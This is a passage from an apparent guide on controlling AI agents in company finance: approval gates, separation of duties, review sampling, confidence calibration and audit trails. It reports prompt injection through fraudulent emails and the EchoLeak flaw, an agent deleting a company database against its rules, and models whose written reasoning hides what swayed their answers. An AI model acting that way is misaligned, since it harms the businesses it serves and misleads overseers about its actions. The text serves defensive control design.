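Many payment frauds work by persuading someone to skip a check. *The 2026 Payments Fraud Outlook* (Association for Financial Professionals, 2026) describes how fraudsters exploit familiar processes and small lapses in verification. If a company's rule against paying accounts outside its register exists only in a manual, a clerk who confuses a new supplier with one approved last week may still send the money. A company that expects its AI agent to be easy to deceive has a strong reason to put the rule into software, where an urgent email from someone posing as the chief executive can't override it.

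This is a good argument for software rules but a weaker one for agents, because the same program can also block a clerk's payment. With equal controls, the agent's advantages are that it doesn't get tired and can compare every invoice with all the earlier ones. The clerk may notice that a familiar supplier is writing in a strange tone, or ask the boss in person. An agent behind firm controls is very likely safer than a clerk working from a manual. It is unclear whether it is also safer than a clerk behind the same controls, and the injection tests can't be used to compare the two because they don't include clerks.

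Rules also need exceptions. Suppose the only supplier of a vital part has changed banks, nobody answers its usual phone number, and it won't ship until the company pays. Strictly blocking the payment could stop the factory, so somebody must be able to override the block. A fraudster can invent the same emergency to persuade that person to use the override. Giving the override to an agent doesn't solve the problem, since agents give in to pressure too, as the office shop's repeated discounts showed.

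The other weakness of agents is that many companies may use the same one. Suppose 1,000 companies receive the same false invoice and each has a 2% chance of paying it. If 1,000 clerks decide independently, about 20 companies will pay, and almost certainly fewer than 100. If all the companies use the same agent, their decisions may be linked. In the extreme case, there is a 98% chance that none of them pays and a 2% chance that they all do. The average is still 20, but an attacker with access to the same agent can look for a weakness in advance and raise that 2% chance.

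The concern is realistic. Cross reports that indirect injection could extract data through EchoLeak, a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot, without the user doing anything. But once someone finds a flaw, the vendor can fix it for all its customers at once, which is much faster than retraining 1,000 clerks.

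## Approval limits, separation of duties and human review

Separation of duties means that no single person or system may create, approve and execute the same payment or entry. Companies adopted this rule long before they used AI, to avoid relying on one person's honesty or accuracy. For example, one employee adds a supplier, a manager approves its invoice and somebody else releases the money. A thief then needs an accomplice, and several people have a chance to notice a mistake.

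### How one agent can undo the separation

An agent with access to email, purchasing, the ledger and the bank can carry out every step of a payment itself. Suppose a criminal emails the agent to say that a software supplier has changed banks. The agent updates the supplier's record, approves a €14,400 invoice, sends the payment and posts the entry. The records all agree because the same agent wrote them using the false information in the email. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) argues that this concentration of authority is a bigger risk than an agent that makes things up.

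A company can also lose the separation of duties by accident. If the agent uses the finance manager's login, it gets the manager's right to approve payments, and the bank can't tell which of them acted. If the accounting software emails the manager a link to approve a payment, an agent that reads the manager's inbox may be able to open the link. An agent with administrator rights can switch off the rule that requires approval.

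In a very small company, an agent can create a separation of duties that didn't exist before. An owner who both enters and pays the bills has nobody to check either step. If an agent prepares the payments and the owner only approves them, those duties are separate, but the owner has to look at the invoice as well as the agent's summary.

### Separate identities and permissions

To restore the separation, a company can give each job its own identity, meaning a separate login or key with its own permissions. One possible arrangement for supplier payments is:

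| Identity | Can read | Can change | Can't do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice agent | Invoice mailbox, supplier register, past coding | Draft bills | Approve bills, edit bank details |
| Payment agent | Approved bills, supplier register, cash forecast | Draft payments | Approve bills, release payments |
| Employee in charge of suppliers | Supplier documents | Supplier register | Release payments |
| Budget manager | Draft bills and their documents | Approval of bills | Edit the register, release payments |
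| Treasurer | Draft payments and approved bills | Release of payments | Edit the register, approve bills |

Permission to draft is especially useful for agents because filling in a bill usually takes much longer than approving it. The agent can do most of the work and leave the approval to someone else. Read access also needs limits, because an agent that can read the payroll and send emails could reveal salaries without changing any records.

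Separate logins restrict what each agent can do, but they don't make two agents that run on the same model independent of each other, as Anthropic's office shop showed. At least one step in the process therefore needs a person or a fixed rule.

A separate identity also makes an agent easier to stop. If the agent shares an employee's login, the company can't revoke the agent's access without locking out the employee. PYMNTS's *The $100 Million CFO’s Playbook for Onboarding AI Agents* (2026) lists instant revocation of access among the essential safeguards.

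### Choosing which actions need approval

Most companies can't have a person study every payment, so they set value thresholds. Suppose a company makes 400 payments a month:

| Size of payment | Payments | Total value | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under €500 | 300 | €45,000 | None, if the supplier is in the register |
| €500 to €10,000 | 80 | €240,000 | One person |
| Over €10,000 | 20 | €600,000 | Two people |

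The €500 threshold cuts the number of approvals by three-quarters, but a person still reviews 95% of the money. The remaining €45,000 a month needs a spending cap and a later check.

Some actions need approval whatever the amount. Changing a supplier's bank details can redirect every later payment to that supplier, even though the change itself moves no money. Adding a supplier, reopening a closed month and changing the approval thresholds also need approval.

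### Approval gates outside the model

An instruction such as "ask before paying more than €500" isn't an approval gate, because the model can misread it or a hostile document can persuade the model to ignore it. A real gate is ordinary software between the agent and the bank, and it works whatever the model does:

1. The agent submits a payment. The software stores the payee, account number, amount and date, and the agent can no longer change them.
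2. The software alerts someone with approval rights and shows that person the stored details next to the invoice.
3. The person signs in and approves or refuses. The software checks the person's rights, and also checks that the same person didn't create the payment.
4. The software sends exactly the stored payment, using a bank key that the agent never has. If nobody answers in time, the request expires.

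*Payment Execution Finality* (2026), an individual proposal for an internet standard, lists what can go wrong if the software doesn't tie the approval closely enough to the payment. The system might pay 5,000.00 when someone approved 50.00, or the payee might change after the approval. The agent might use approval for an internal transfer to make an instant payment to an outsider. A second payment provider might repeat a payment that the first has already completed. An approval should therefore cover one payee, amount, payment method, purpose and agent, and it should work only once.

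Aion, a finance platform for growing businesses, launched an AI agent on 2 November 2026 for work such as paying bills, following up on invoices and preparing reports for the close, according to O'Bannon (2026), in *Aion Launches AI Agent for Business Finance, Banking, Payments, Cards & Credit*. Its approval rule is unusually clear. AI AdValorem's *The AI Finance Desk* (2026) reports that before the agent can pay, submit, sign, send or delete anything, someone with approval rights must sign in to Aion and approve it there. Users can also talk to the agent through Slack, Claude or ChatGPT, but typing "yes" in those chats does not count as approval.

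An agent that accepts "yes" in a chat as approval for a payment can make several mistakes. If it has just mentioned three payments, the reply doesn't make clear which one the manager means. The person typing may have no right to approve payments, or may have taken over a colleague's chat account. The agent could also mistake text in an email for the manager's reply.

The only exception Aion allows is a standing order, which the customer has to set up. It lets the agent make a recurring payment to a named payee, on a fixed schedule and up to a fixed amount, without asking each time. The limits of several standing orders add up, as spending caps do. AI AdValorem notes that no independent source has published the agent's error rates, so Aion's rule is a good example of an approval gate but not evidence that the agent prepares payments correctly.

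The payments company Stripe ties its approval requirement to the key that the agent's software uses to identify itself. According to Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals*, a designated reviewer approves or denies a request. Stripe then completes an approved action automatically and discards a denied one. A customer can require approval for refunds, changes of bank account, and the creation, change or deletion of approval rules.

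Stripe can require approval for outbound payments, outbound transfers, payouts and currency conversions only if the request comes from a key that the customer has marked as belonging to an agent. If a developer gives the agent an ordinary key, this requirement doesn't apply. A company should test this by having the agent request a very small payment and checking that it waits for approval.

Atlar, which sells software for managing company cash, does allow approval in a chat. Its *Agentic workflows, new agent architecture, skills, and more* describes a card in the conversation that shows the proposed transfer. The user can correct the amount, recipient or payment details and then approve the transfer. This may be no weaker than Aion's rule. A button that approves one exact transfer can be a sound control if only a signed-in person with the right permissions can press it, whereas a typed "yes"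 requires the model to interpret what the person meant.

Atlar also lets users approve an automated workflow's suggestions in bulk. That saves time if someone has read the list, but a user can also approve 50 unread transfers with one click. Software can make bulk approval safer by excluding large payments and payments to new payees, so that a person has to open each of those individually.

### What happened when accountants used AI

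All these gates depend on the person who approves. The best field evidence on how accountants work with AI is a 2026 study in the *Journal of Accounting Research* by Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT. They surveyed 277 accountants and analysed hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and medium-sized firms that used one vendor's AI accounting software. The software classified transactions, summarised contracts and looked for anomalies, but people still did much of the work.

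MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive* reports that about 10% of the surveyed accountants used AI in their daily routines and another 10% had never tried it. Of those surveyed, 62% worried about errors, 43% about data security and 37% about job stability, according to Murray (2025) in *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the “Boring” Stuff*.

| Difference among AI users | What it measures | Why AI may not be the whole cause |
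|---|---|---|
| 55% more client support per week | How much client work accountants handled | Firms with more clients had more reason to adopt AI |
| About 8.5% of working time moved away from data entry | How accountants divided their time | Firms may have reorganised the work at the same time |
| 12% more detail in the ledger | Number of different accounts in use | Firms that wanted more detail may have chosen the software |
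| Monthly close 7.5 days faster | Time until the monthly statements were final | Better-organised firms may have adopted AI first |

Murray describes the time saving as 8.5% less time on routine processing, but Choi and Xie's summary of their own study refers to 8.5% of all the accountant's time. For someone who spends 20 hours of a 40-hour week on routine work, that would save 3.4 hours a week rather than the 1.7 implied by Murray's description.

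Firms that used AI still took almost two weeks to finish their monthly statements, and the others took over a week longer. The extra ledger detail is useful if, for example, it separates bonuses from benefits. But it doesn't show that the entries were right, because an agent that wrongly spreads one supplier's bills across three accounts also adds detail.

The firms chose whether to use AI, so none of the four differences was clearly caused by it. Choi and Xie acknowledge this problem in their trial registration, *Human + AI in Accounting* (2024), and planned an experiment to address part of it. A coin flip would decide which accountants got AI help with tasks such as categorising transactions, with 50 accountants in each group. In their summary, they describe the experiment as a pilot with preliminary results on AI errors, so the pilot doesn't settle how much of the 7.5 days is due to AI.

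The findings on experience matter most for approvals. When the software gave a suggestion a low confidence score, senior accountants tended to step in, while junior staff were more likely to accept it. Senior accountants also gained more from using AI. The comparison wasn't randomised, and senior and junior accountants may handle different clients. Still, it suggests that companies should keep experienced people on approvals rather than leave them to new recruits. MIT Sloan also reports that accountants in general tended to follow the AI on uncertain transactions, where a second opinion would be most useful.

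### How many errors reviewers miss

A reviewer can read a document carefully and still miss most of its errors. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave managers five documents with planted errors and 20 minutes to review as many as they could. Finance managers checked budgets, and human resources managers checked job descriptions. The analysis covers 813 people, about half of them in finance.

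The researchers told some managers that an AI tool had drafted the documents. Among these managers, those at companies that don't list AI agents on their organisation charts caught about 42% of the errors, and about 71% of the passages they flagged were wrong.

Other managers were told that the same documents came from either an "AI employee" or a human one. On average, the label made no clear difference to their accuracy, so the low detection rate seems to reflect a weakness of hurried review in general rather than of reviewing AI work. An accountant with more time and the invoice at hand would probably catch more.

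The label did seem to matter in the 23% of companies that already list agents on their organisation charts. Calling the author an AI employee instead of a tool lowered these managers' accuracy score from 0.44 to about 0.37, a fall of 16%. The score combines the share of errors caught with the share of flags that were right. Managers also took less personal responsibility for the documents, and more of them asked for another reviewer. This evidence is weaker because the group was small, with perhaps 60 managers for each version. Even so, Wiles sensibly advises in HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* that every agent should have a named owner who answers for its mistakes.

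Asking for another reviewer isn't a reliable remedy. When there was no penalty for asking, 98% of managers in the comparison group did so. If an approval screen has a "send to a colleague" button with no penalty for using it, the colleague may end up with almost the whole queue. People also evidently find it hard to tell when they have reviewed something badly. When Wiles and colleagues changed the rules so that managers gained from asking only if they had caught fewer than half the errors, about 45% asked, and about 58% of managers made the right choice, only a little better than chance.

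If two reviewers each catch 42% of errors and their misses are unrelated, together they catch 66% (1 − 0.58²). They catch fewer if both overlook the same errors, or if each relies on the other to read carefully. Three people approved Citibank's mistaken payment to Revlon's lenders.

### When the queue grows

An agent can prepare entries much faster than anyone can read them. An accountant with five hours a day for approvals can spend three minutes on each of 100 entries, but only 30 seconds on each of 600. Thirty seconds is enough to compare the amount with the invoice but not to open the contract.

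Nobody seems to have measured how the share of errors that accountants catch changes as their review queue grows, but they already have a lot to check. According to figures from the accounting software vendor Sage, cited in Oliver's *Is AI Cutting Accounting Jobs?*, nearly half of finance professionals spend more than 15 hours a week checking AI's work, and 19% spend over 30. These figures don't show how often the checking finds errors.

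An agent's explanations can add to the reviewer's work. In *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), a test of agents on audit tasks, agents worked considerably faster than auditors. But they tended to write too much about how they reached an answer and didn't state clearly what the evidence showed, which may reduce the time saved. For an approval, a short note is better, with the payee, the amount, a link to the invoice and any changes since the last payment.

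A company can test how well its reviewers catch errors by adding known errors to the queue, as long as the software removes them before anything posts. If a reviewer finds 9 of 20, the estimated detection rate is 45%, although the true rate could plausibly be from 23% to 68%. Repeating the test each month narrows that range and shows whether accuracy falls in the busiest week.

### How many entries to sample

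Reviewing a random sample of an agent's entries can show that its error rate is below some limit. If a share p of all entries is wrong, the chance that n random entries contain no error is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a team checks 299 random entries and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, because at a rate of 1% the chance of finding none would be 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, the team would need to check 2,995 entries and find no errors.

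This assumes that reviewers notice every error in the sample. If they notice only a share d, the formula becomes (1 − d × p)ⁿ, and the sample has to be larger:

| Error rate to rule out | Reviewers notice every error | They notice half | They notice 42% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 119 | 142 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 | 712 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 | 7,132 |

A company that posts only 1,000 entries a month can check a somewhat smaller sample, because 299 entries are a large share of the total. If reviewers notice every error, a sample of about 260 entries with no errors is enough to rule out ten or more errors in the month.

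A team that finds one wrong entry in a sample of 299 can't claim an error rate below 1%. For that, it would have needed a sample of 473 with no more than one error. It also can't correct the entry and keep drawing new samples until one is clean, because even an agent with a 1% error rate will eventually produce a clean sample by luck.

### Large and unusual entries

A random sample can easily miss a particular wrong entry. If a company posts 10,000 entries and checks 299 of them, a wrong €400,000 entry has a 97% chance of going unchecked. The 1% limit also applies to the number of wrong entries rather than their value, so almost 100 of the 10,000 could be wrong, and those could be the largest ones. The company should therefore review every entry above a certain amount and sample the rest.

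Random samples also often miss mistakes that repeat in a small part of the ledger. Suppose the agent puts all 12 entries for one supplier in the wrong account. A random sample of 299 entries from 10,000 has a 31% chance of including any of them. Reviewing the first entry for every new supplier takes much less work than enlarging the sample.

Other entries that need a full review include those without a source document, those the agent made after a check failed, and payments just below an approval threshold. Accruals are worth sampling separately. If 8 of a company's 50 accruals are wrong and its other 950 entries are right, the overall error rate is 0.8%, but the error rate for accruals is 16%.

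### Everything, exceptions or a sample

In the earlier example, an agent posts 1,000 entries with 20 errors, and a checker produces 26 warnings, 16 of which point to real errors. A reviewer takes two minutes per entry and notices half of the errors.

| What the reviewer checks | Entries | Time | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1,000 | 33 hours | 10 |
| Only the exceptions that the checker flags | 26 | 52 minutes | 8 |
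| A random sample | 299 | 10 hours | About 3 |

Reviewing only the entries that the checker flags finds nearly as many errors as reviewing every entry, and it takes less than 3% of the time. A reviewer who spends the saved hours on the 26 flagged entries may well notice more than half of the errors among them. But if the checker shares half of the agent's mistakes, it flags only eight errors and the reviewer finds four. A team that looks only at flagged entries won't discover that the checker is missing the others.

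*Machine learning for journal entry testing* (2026) tests software that ranks ledger entries by how unusual they look, on the assumption that people have time to check only a limited number. For part of the test, the researchers planted five types of anomaly in anonymised ledgers from DATEV, a German accounting software provider. They point out that the test scores reflect real audit risks only if those risks match the chosen types. A company that buys such software should test it with mistakes its own agent has made.

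Random sampling finds the fewest errors, but it is the only one of the three methods that can estimate how many errors the checker missed without much reviewing. A practical combination is reviewing all exceptions, all large entries and a random sample of the rest. Reviewing everything still makes sense during an agent's first weeks, and when mistakes are costly and there are few items, as with payments to new suppliers.

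### Why confidence scores need calibration

Many systems send an entry to a person only when the model's confidence score is low. This works if the scores match actual accuracy, so that about 90% of entries with 90% confidence are correct. Calibration means checking the scores against known answers and adjusting them for any difference.

Software's confidence scores can be too low for its actual accuracy. *Automated Population-Level Audit Assurance via AI-Based Document Intelligence* (2026) tested software that read balances, minimum payments and dates from account statements. The software's average confidence was 0.781, although it read nearly all the fields correctly. A company that required 0.9 before skipping human review would probably have had people check many correct fields.

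Scores that are too high are more dangerous. To calibrate a coding agent, a company can run it on 1,000 past entries whose correct accounts it has confirmed, and group the results by the agent's stated confidence. For example:

| Stated confidence | Entries | Correct | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | 600 | 588 | 98% |
| 80% to 95% | 250 | 200 | 80% |
| Below 80% | 150 | 75 | 50% |

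The middle group is less accurate than its scores suggest, so the agent shouldn't post those entries without human review. Even in the top group, 12 of the 600 entries are wrong, and a 95% threshold would let all 12 through.

The company needs to calibrate the agent's confidence scores separately for each kind of work, because they may be reliable for card purchases and meaningless for accruals. It also has to recalibrate them when the vendor changes the model. CPA Practice Advisor's *Point, Don’t Fix* recommends using risk and dollar value as well as confidence to decide whether a junior employee or a qualified accountant reviews an item. That is safer than using the score alone, since an agent can be wrong about a €400,000 payment even when its confidence score is high.

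### Giving an agent more autonomy in stages

A company can begin with a parallel run, in which the agent and the staff do the same work separately and only the staff's version is used. The staff should finish before they see the agent's answers, because otherwise they may follow those answers, as the accountants in Choi and Xie's study tended to do.

Suppose the agent's version and the staff's differ on 60 of 1,000 entries. An experienced accountant finds that the agent was wrong in 35 cases, the staff were wrong in 15, and both treatments were defensible in the other ten. The agent's error rate is then at least 3.5%. It may be higher, because the agent and the staff can make the same mistake, so the accountant should also sample the 940 entries on which they agreed. The run should include the end of a quarter, when the hardest accruals come up.

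After that, the agent can draft real entries and a person can post them. Once the drafts rarely need correction, the agent can post entries or make payments after approval. Finally, the company can let it act alone on one narrow kind of work, such as card purchases under €200 from suppliers with at least six earlier entries.

O'Bannon (2026) writes in *Extend's AI Agents Are Built to Earn Trust* that the expense and card company Extend starts its agent on matching receipts to card transactions, with finance teams in control of every decision. This is a sensible first task because a person can check a match at a glance and undo a wrong one without having to recover any money.

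Before each increase in the agent's authority, the company should write down what would justify it and what would reverse it. For example, the agent may post card purchases alone after 598 correct entries in a random sample, if tests show that reviewers notice half the errors. It goes back to drafting if reviewers find more than a set number of mistakes in a monthly sample. It also goes back if the vendor replaces the model, because the earlier results came from a different system.

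Some kinds of work happen too rarely to ever supply enough evidence for removing human approval. A company with 25 accruals a month needs a year to collect 299, even if it checks every one and reviewers notice every error. By then the vendor will probably have changed the model at least once. The company should expect to require a person's approval permanently for accruals and for rarer events such as a new loan.

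## Audit trails and responsibility for the accounts

An auditor or a tax inspector may ask about an entry years after an agent made it. By then the person who approved it may have left, and the vendor has probably retired the agent's model. The company can answer only from its audit trail, the record that links a figure in the accounts to its source documents and to every person or program that changed it.

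### What an auditor has to establish

An external auditor is an independent accountant who examines a company's accounts and gives an opinion on them. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditors of US public companies. The PCAOB's *AS 1105*, its standard on audit evidence, sorts the claims that a company makes in its accounts into five categories. For the €12,000 software subscription, they lead to these questions:

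| Category | Question | Where the auditor can look |
|---|---|---|
| Existence or occurrence | Did the company really buy the subscription? | Contract, list of users |
| Completeness | Has the company recorded everything it owes this supplier? | Supplier's statement of account, later invoices |
| Valuation or allocation | Is the price right, and does €1,000 belong in January? | Price and service period on the invoice |
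| Rights and obligations | Does this company owe the money, or does its subsidiary? | Names on the contract |
| Presentation and disclosure | Is the cost in the right account? | Coding policy, chart of accounts |

The auditor checks whether an entry was approved separately from whether it is correct, because neither guarantees the other. The company's records should contain evidence that someone with the authority to spend €12,000 agreed to the purchase, and that someone with the right to post entries accepted this one.

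Under AS 1105, an original document is generally more reliable evidence than a converted copy, so a company should keep the PDF exactly as it arrived, along with the fields the agent extracted. This becomes more important under new requirements for financial years that begin on or after 15 December 2025, a date confirmed by the SEC, the US securities regulator. Under these requirements, auditors must find out how a company received and processed electronic information from outsiders. They must also test whether the company altered it, or test the controls that should prevent this.

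Somebody has to open the document linked to an entry to check that it's the right one, because models in the FinBalance test often cited the wrong document for a correct entry.

### The record for one software invoice

The most specific advice on what to record comes from COSO, a group of five American accounting and auditing associations. Most US public companies use its general framework to assess their internal controls. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) recommends that companies keep logs of prompts, outputs, system messages, the model version, its settings and any plugins, at least where AI affects something significant. For the software invoice, a usable record could look like this:

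| Part of the record | What it holds |
|---|---|
| Source documents | The original PDF and the email it came with |
| Data read | The supplier's register entry, last year's coding of the same subscription, the coding policy in force that day |
| Model and instructions | Exact model version, settings, version 14 of the company's prompt |
| Tool calls | Each search and each request to create an entry, with its time, input and result |
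| Changes made | A draft debiting €12,000 to prepaid expenses and €2,400 to recoverable VAT, and crediting €14,400 to accounts payable, with twelve monthly releases |
| Checks | Debits equal credits; no duplicate invoice found |
| Approver | The budget manager, signed in under her own name on 5 January, what the screen showed her and what she corrected |

The accounting software usually records who changed an entry and when, while the agent's harness records the prompts and tool calls. The two records need a common reference, such as the entry number, or nobody will be able to connect them later. If several agents handle an invoice, the company should also keep what each one passed to the next. One agent's summary of a contract may leave out an important clause, and the next agent's log will show only that it followed the summary.

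The agent must not be able to edit or delete its own log. Access to the log also needs to be restricted, because the log of an agent that handles payroll will contain salaries. COSO describes the aim as "traceability, not paperwork" and suggests keeping more detail where a mistake would cost more. For example, a ten-year lease needs a fuller record than a coffee receipt.

### How long German and British companies must keep it

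German law requires companies to keep their ledgers for ten years and their invoices for eight. The period starts at the end of the calendar year, so a company must keep an invoice from January 2026 until the end of 2034. Eight years ago, in 2018, OpenAI had only just released its first GPT model. At that pace of change, there is little chance that a company could rerun today's agent when an inspector asks about its work, so it has to store what the agent produced at the time.

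German law forbids changing an entry in a way that hides what it originally contained. An agent should correct a mistake with a new entry and leave the old one visible. The finance ministry's rules on digital bookkeeping, known as GoBD, call for a written description of how documents move from arrival to archive, including past versions of the process. These rules bind tax offices rather than companies, but an office that finds the books unreliable can estimate the tax itself. An agent's instructions determine how it processes an invoice, so a careful company will keep old versions of the instructions with the process description.

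In the UK, the Companies Act 2006 requires companies to keep accounting records that show and explain their transactions. Private companies must keep these records for three years and public companies for six, although tax law generally requires both to keep them for six.

### Logs, explanations and evidence

Suppose an agent receives a €12,000 invoice for a software subscription that runs from January to December. It misses the service period and posts the whole amount to software expense in January instead of spreading it over the year. Its log accurately records that it opened the invoice at 9:14 and created the entry at 9:15, and its explanation, "Software subscription, posted to software expense," sounds sensible. A reviewer could find the error only by checking the entry against the invoice.

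The British Post Office's use of Horizon, its accounting software, shows the danger of treating a system's records as proof. Horizon showed false shortfalls in branch accounts, and courts convicted more than 900 people who ran or worked in post offices in cases that relied on its data. Staff at Fujitsu, which supplied the software, could also change branch accounts remotely without the branch knowing. Although Horizon was ordinary software, an AI agent's log deserves the same caution.

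A model's explanation is weaker evidence than its log, because the model may not describe how it reached its answer. Anthropic tested this in 2025 by giving models multiple-choice questions and then adding a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured one answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. In other research that year, Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path inside the model estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had found the sum, the model described carrying the one, as schools teach.

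These models are old, and written reasoning is still useful. OpenAI found in late 2025 that a monitor caught misbehaviour much more often when it could read a model's reasoning than when it saw only the model's actions and answers. But vendors often give customers only a summary of the reasoning, so a company may have no full version to keep.

An agent's explanation after something goes wrong needs even more care. ICAEW's *AI agents behaving badly* (2026) describes how a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. When the founder asked why, the agent quoted its rule against destructive commands and replied that it had violated every principle it was given. Anyone can check whether the rule existed, but the reply doesn't explain why the agent broke it or why it had the access to do so.

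Under AS 1105, auditors already need more than staff's answers to their questions to conclude that a control works. They also can't make up for poor evidence by collecting more of the same type, so five matching explanations from an agent aren't much better than one. Having the agent state the page and line where it found the service period is more useful, because a reviewer can look there.

### Testing a control that may change

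The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law passed in 2002 after the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, requires the management of public companies to assess their controls over financial reporting every year. At most larger companies, the auditor must also give an opinion on those controls. The PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the standard for that opinion, defines a material weakness as a flaw that leaves a reasonable possibility that the company won't prevent or detect a material misstatement in time. "Material" means large or important enough to matter to investors.

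A company whose agent can post very large entries without review may have to report a material weakness, even if every entry so far has been correct. The auditor has to test a control directly, because the absence of errors in the accounts doesn't show that the control works.

Ordinary code makes this fairly easy. A program that blocks any invoice above the order price does the same thing every time. AS 2201 lets the auditor rely on an earlier year's test of a fully automated control if the auditor verifies that it hasn't changed, and if the company's controls over program changes and access still work. A language model fits this approach badly, for two reasons.

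First, the agent's answers vary, so a single successful test proves little. Suppose the agent assigned the software invoice to prepaid expenses in January, but chooses software expense when the auditor reruns it in March. Only the stored output shows what happened in January, and neither run shows which account is right. *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), from the UK's Financial Reporting Council, mentions a setting called temperature that affects how much a model's answers vary. A lower temperature makes repeated tests more consistent, but the agent may then give the same wrong answer each time.

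Second, the vendor can replace the model without telling anyone. Suppose it does so on 1 September and the auditor has spread 60 tests evenly over the year. Forty of those tests cover a model the company no longer uses, and only 20 cover the new one. If the new model fails one time in ten, it has a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of passing all 20. If it fails one time in twenty, the chance is 36%. The replacement matters especially under AS 2201 because the auditor's opinion describes the controls on a particular date, normally the last day of the financial year.

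A control can stop working even when the model stays the same. In one of COSO's example cases, an AI system recorded monthly accruals based on past invoices. When a supplier switched from monthly to quarterly billing, the system failed to record the accrual. The accounting team noticed the omission in its month-end review, but the close took longer and the following month needed an adjustment. The team then added an alert for changes in billing patterns.

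To keep such a control testable, a company can fix the model version where the vendor allows it, and run a set of past cases with confirmed answers before accepting a new version. It can also record the version with each entry, so the auditor can sample each period separately. COSO also recommends having more than one person approve any change to the confidence threshold at which an agent posts by itself, and sampling the entries it posts after the change.

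It is simpler not to use the agent as a control. COSO distinguishes companies that rely on AI for a control from those that don't. If an agent matches entries to documents and a manager approves the posting from the agent's output alone, the company relies on the agent and needs records of the prompt, model version, sampling and exceptions. If the manager repeats the matching on a sample and documents it, COSO accepts that less evidence about the agent may be enough. But reviewers miss many errors, so the manager's work needs testing too. An approval gate in ordinary code requires neither evidence about the agent nor tests of a manager's review, although it can't judge the accounting.

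COSO also expects companies to increasingly define control failure by ranges of acceptable error rather than pass or fail. That seems reasonable for an agent's draft coding, where a few corrections are normal. It would be a bad rule for a control that blocks unapproved payments, because one failure could cost more than all the wrong drafts combined.

### Reports on outside software providers

Most companies rent their accounting software and can't inspect how the vendor runs it. In the US they usually ask for a System and Organization Controls (SOC) report, in which an independent accountant examines the vendor's controls. A SOC 1 report covers controls that affect customers' financial reporting. A SOC 2 report covers matters such as security and privacy, so a good one may not show whether the agent's entries are right.

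AS 2201 sets out what the auditor should look for in a report on a provider:

- **Tests.** A report that only describes the controls isn't evidence that they worked.
- **Dates.** If the tests ended in September and the company's year ends in December, the auditor should ask what has changed since. A new model in October would be a good example.
- **The customer's part.** The vendor's controls may work only if customers do something themselves, such as checking each draft. A company that switches on automatic posting no longer meets that condition.

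Many accounting products run on a model from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, and the product vendor's report on its controls may leave out the model supplier's controls. The finance team should check this before it treats the report as covering the whole agent.

The quality of the reports also varies. The *Journal of Accountancy* reports that the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, is concerned about SOC 2 engagements with identical reports, risk assessments and sample sizes for different vendors. Another article in the journal, *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, describes large numbers of vendors offering faster, cheaper reports. KPMG says the criteria for SOC 2 are also changing, and lists the reliability of AI models among the topics these reports may need to cover.

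### Which guidance binds and which advises

No accounting or auditing regulator in the US or UK appears to have issued a binding rule specifically on companies' use of AI agents in their accounting. CalCPA, the California accountants' society, says older standards still largely govern AI tools in auditing. Newer publications mostly explain how to apply those standards.

| Publication | Written for | Status |
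|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act; Companies Act; German bookkeeping law | Companies and those who run them | Law |
| AS 1105 and AS 2201 | Auditors of US public companies | Binding |
| PCAOB examples on electronic information, October 2025 | The same auditors | Advice from staff |
| AICPA questions and answers on technology, October 2025 | US auditors | Advice |
| COSO's AI guidance, February 2026 | Companies and auditors | Advice |
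| FRC's AI guidance, March 2026 | Technical teams at UK audit firms | Advice |
| AICPA practice aid on AI, October 2026 | US auditors | Advice |

The PCAOB's *Examples of Evaluating the Reliability of External Information* states that it gives the staff's views and that the board hasn't approved it. RSM's *AICPA issues TQAs on use of technology* (2025) describes the AICPA's answers as nonauthoritative. Nonbinding advice can still matter a great deal, since a company that ignored COSO's list of logs may struggle to give its auditor the evidence that the binding standards require.

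The FRC's guidance covers the tools that auditors use, but the faults it lists apply equally to a company's agents: invented information, omissions, distortions, faulty reasoning and inconsistencies. It also warns that information can become distorted as it passes through several components, even when each works properly. According to Hinks (2026), in *Auditors warned they remain accountable despite use of AI*, the guidance is firm that people remain accountable for the quality of an audit.

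The AICPA's practice aid covers the use of AI by both companies and their auditors. Bacudo (2026), in *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors*, reports that the aid advises auditors to find out early how much a company relies on AI in its financial reporting, either directly or through other departments. A finance team can prepare by listing its agents and the accounts each one affects. The AICPA has not yet added its detailed guidance on judging audit evidence when a company uses AI, which is the part finance teams need most.

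The PCAOB has been slower. In November 2025 one of its members, Christina Ho, said it had fallen behind on technology, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances* (2025). The board got new leadership in February 2026 and asked the public what to work on. Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026) reports that commenters in dozens of letters asked the board to put AI and private equity's role in accounting at the top of the list. The board's October agenda update, reported in *PCAOB updates agenda after comment period* (Hagy, 2026), is only an early step toward a standard.

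### Who answers for false accounts and tax returns

Software can't sign accounts or stand trial, so the law holds the company and the people who run it responsible. At US public companies, the chief executive and the chief financial officer must certify each quarterly and annual report, including that they are responsible for the controls behind it and have evaluated them. Certifying a report they know to be false is a crime. Unknowingly certifying an agent's mistake isn't, but it could still cost them money. If a listed company has to correct a material error in its accounts, stock exchange rules generally require it to take back any bonus that executives received because of the wrong figures, regardless of who or what caused the error.

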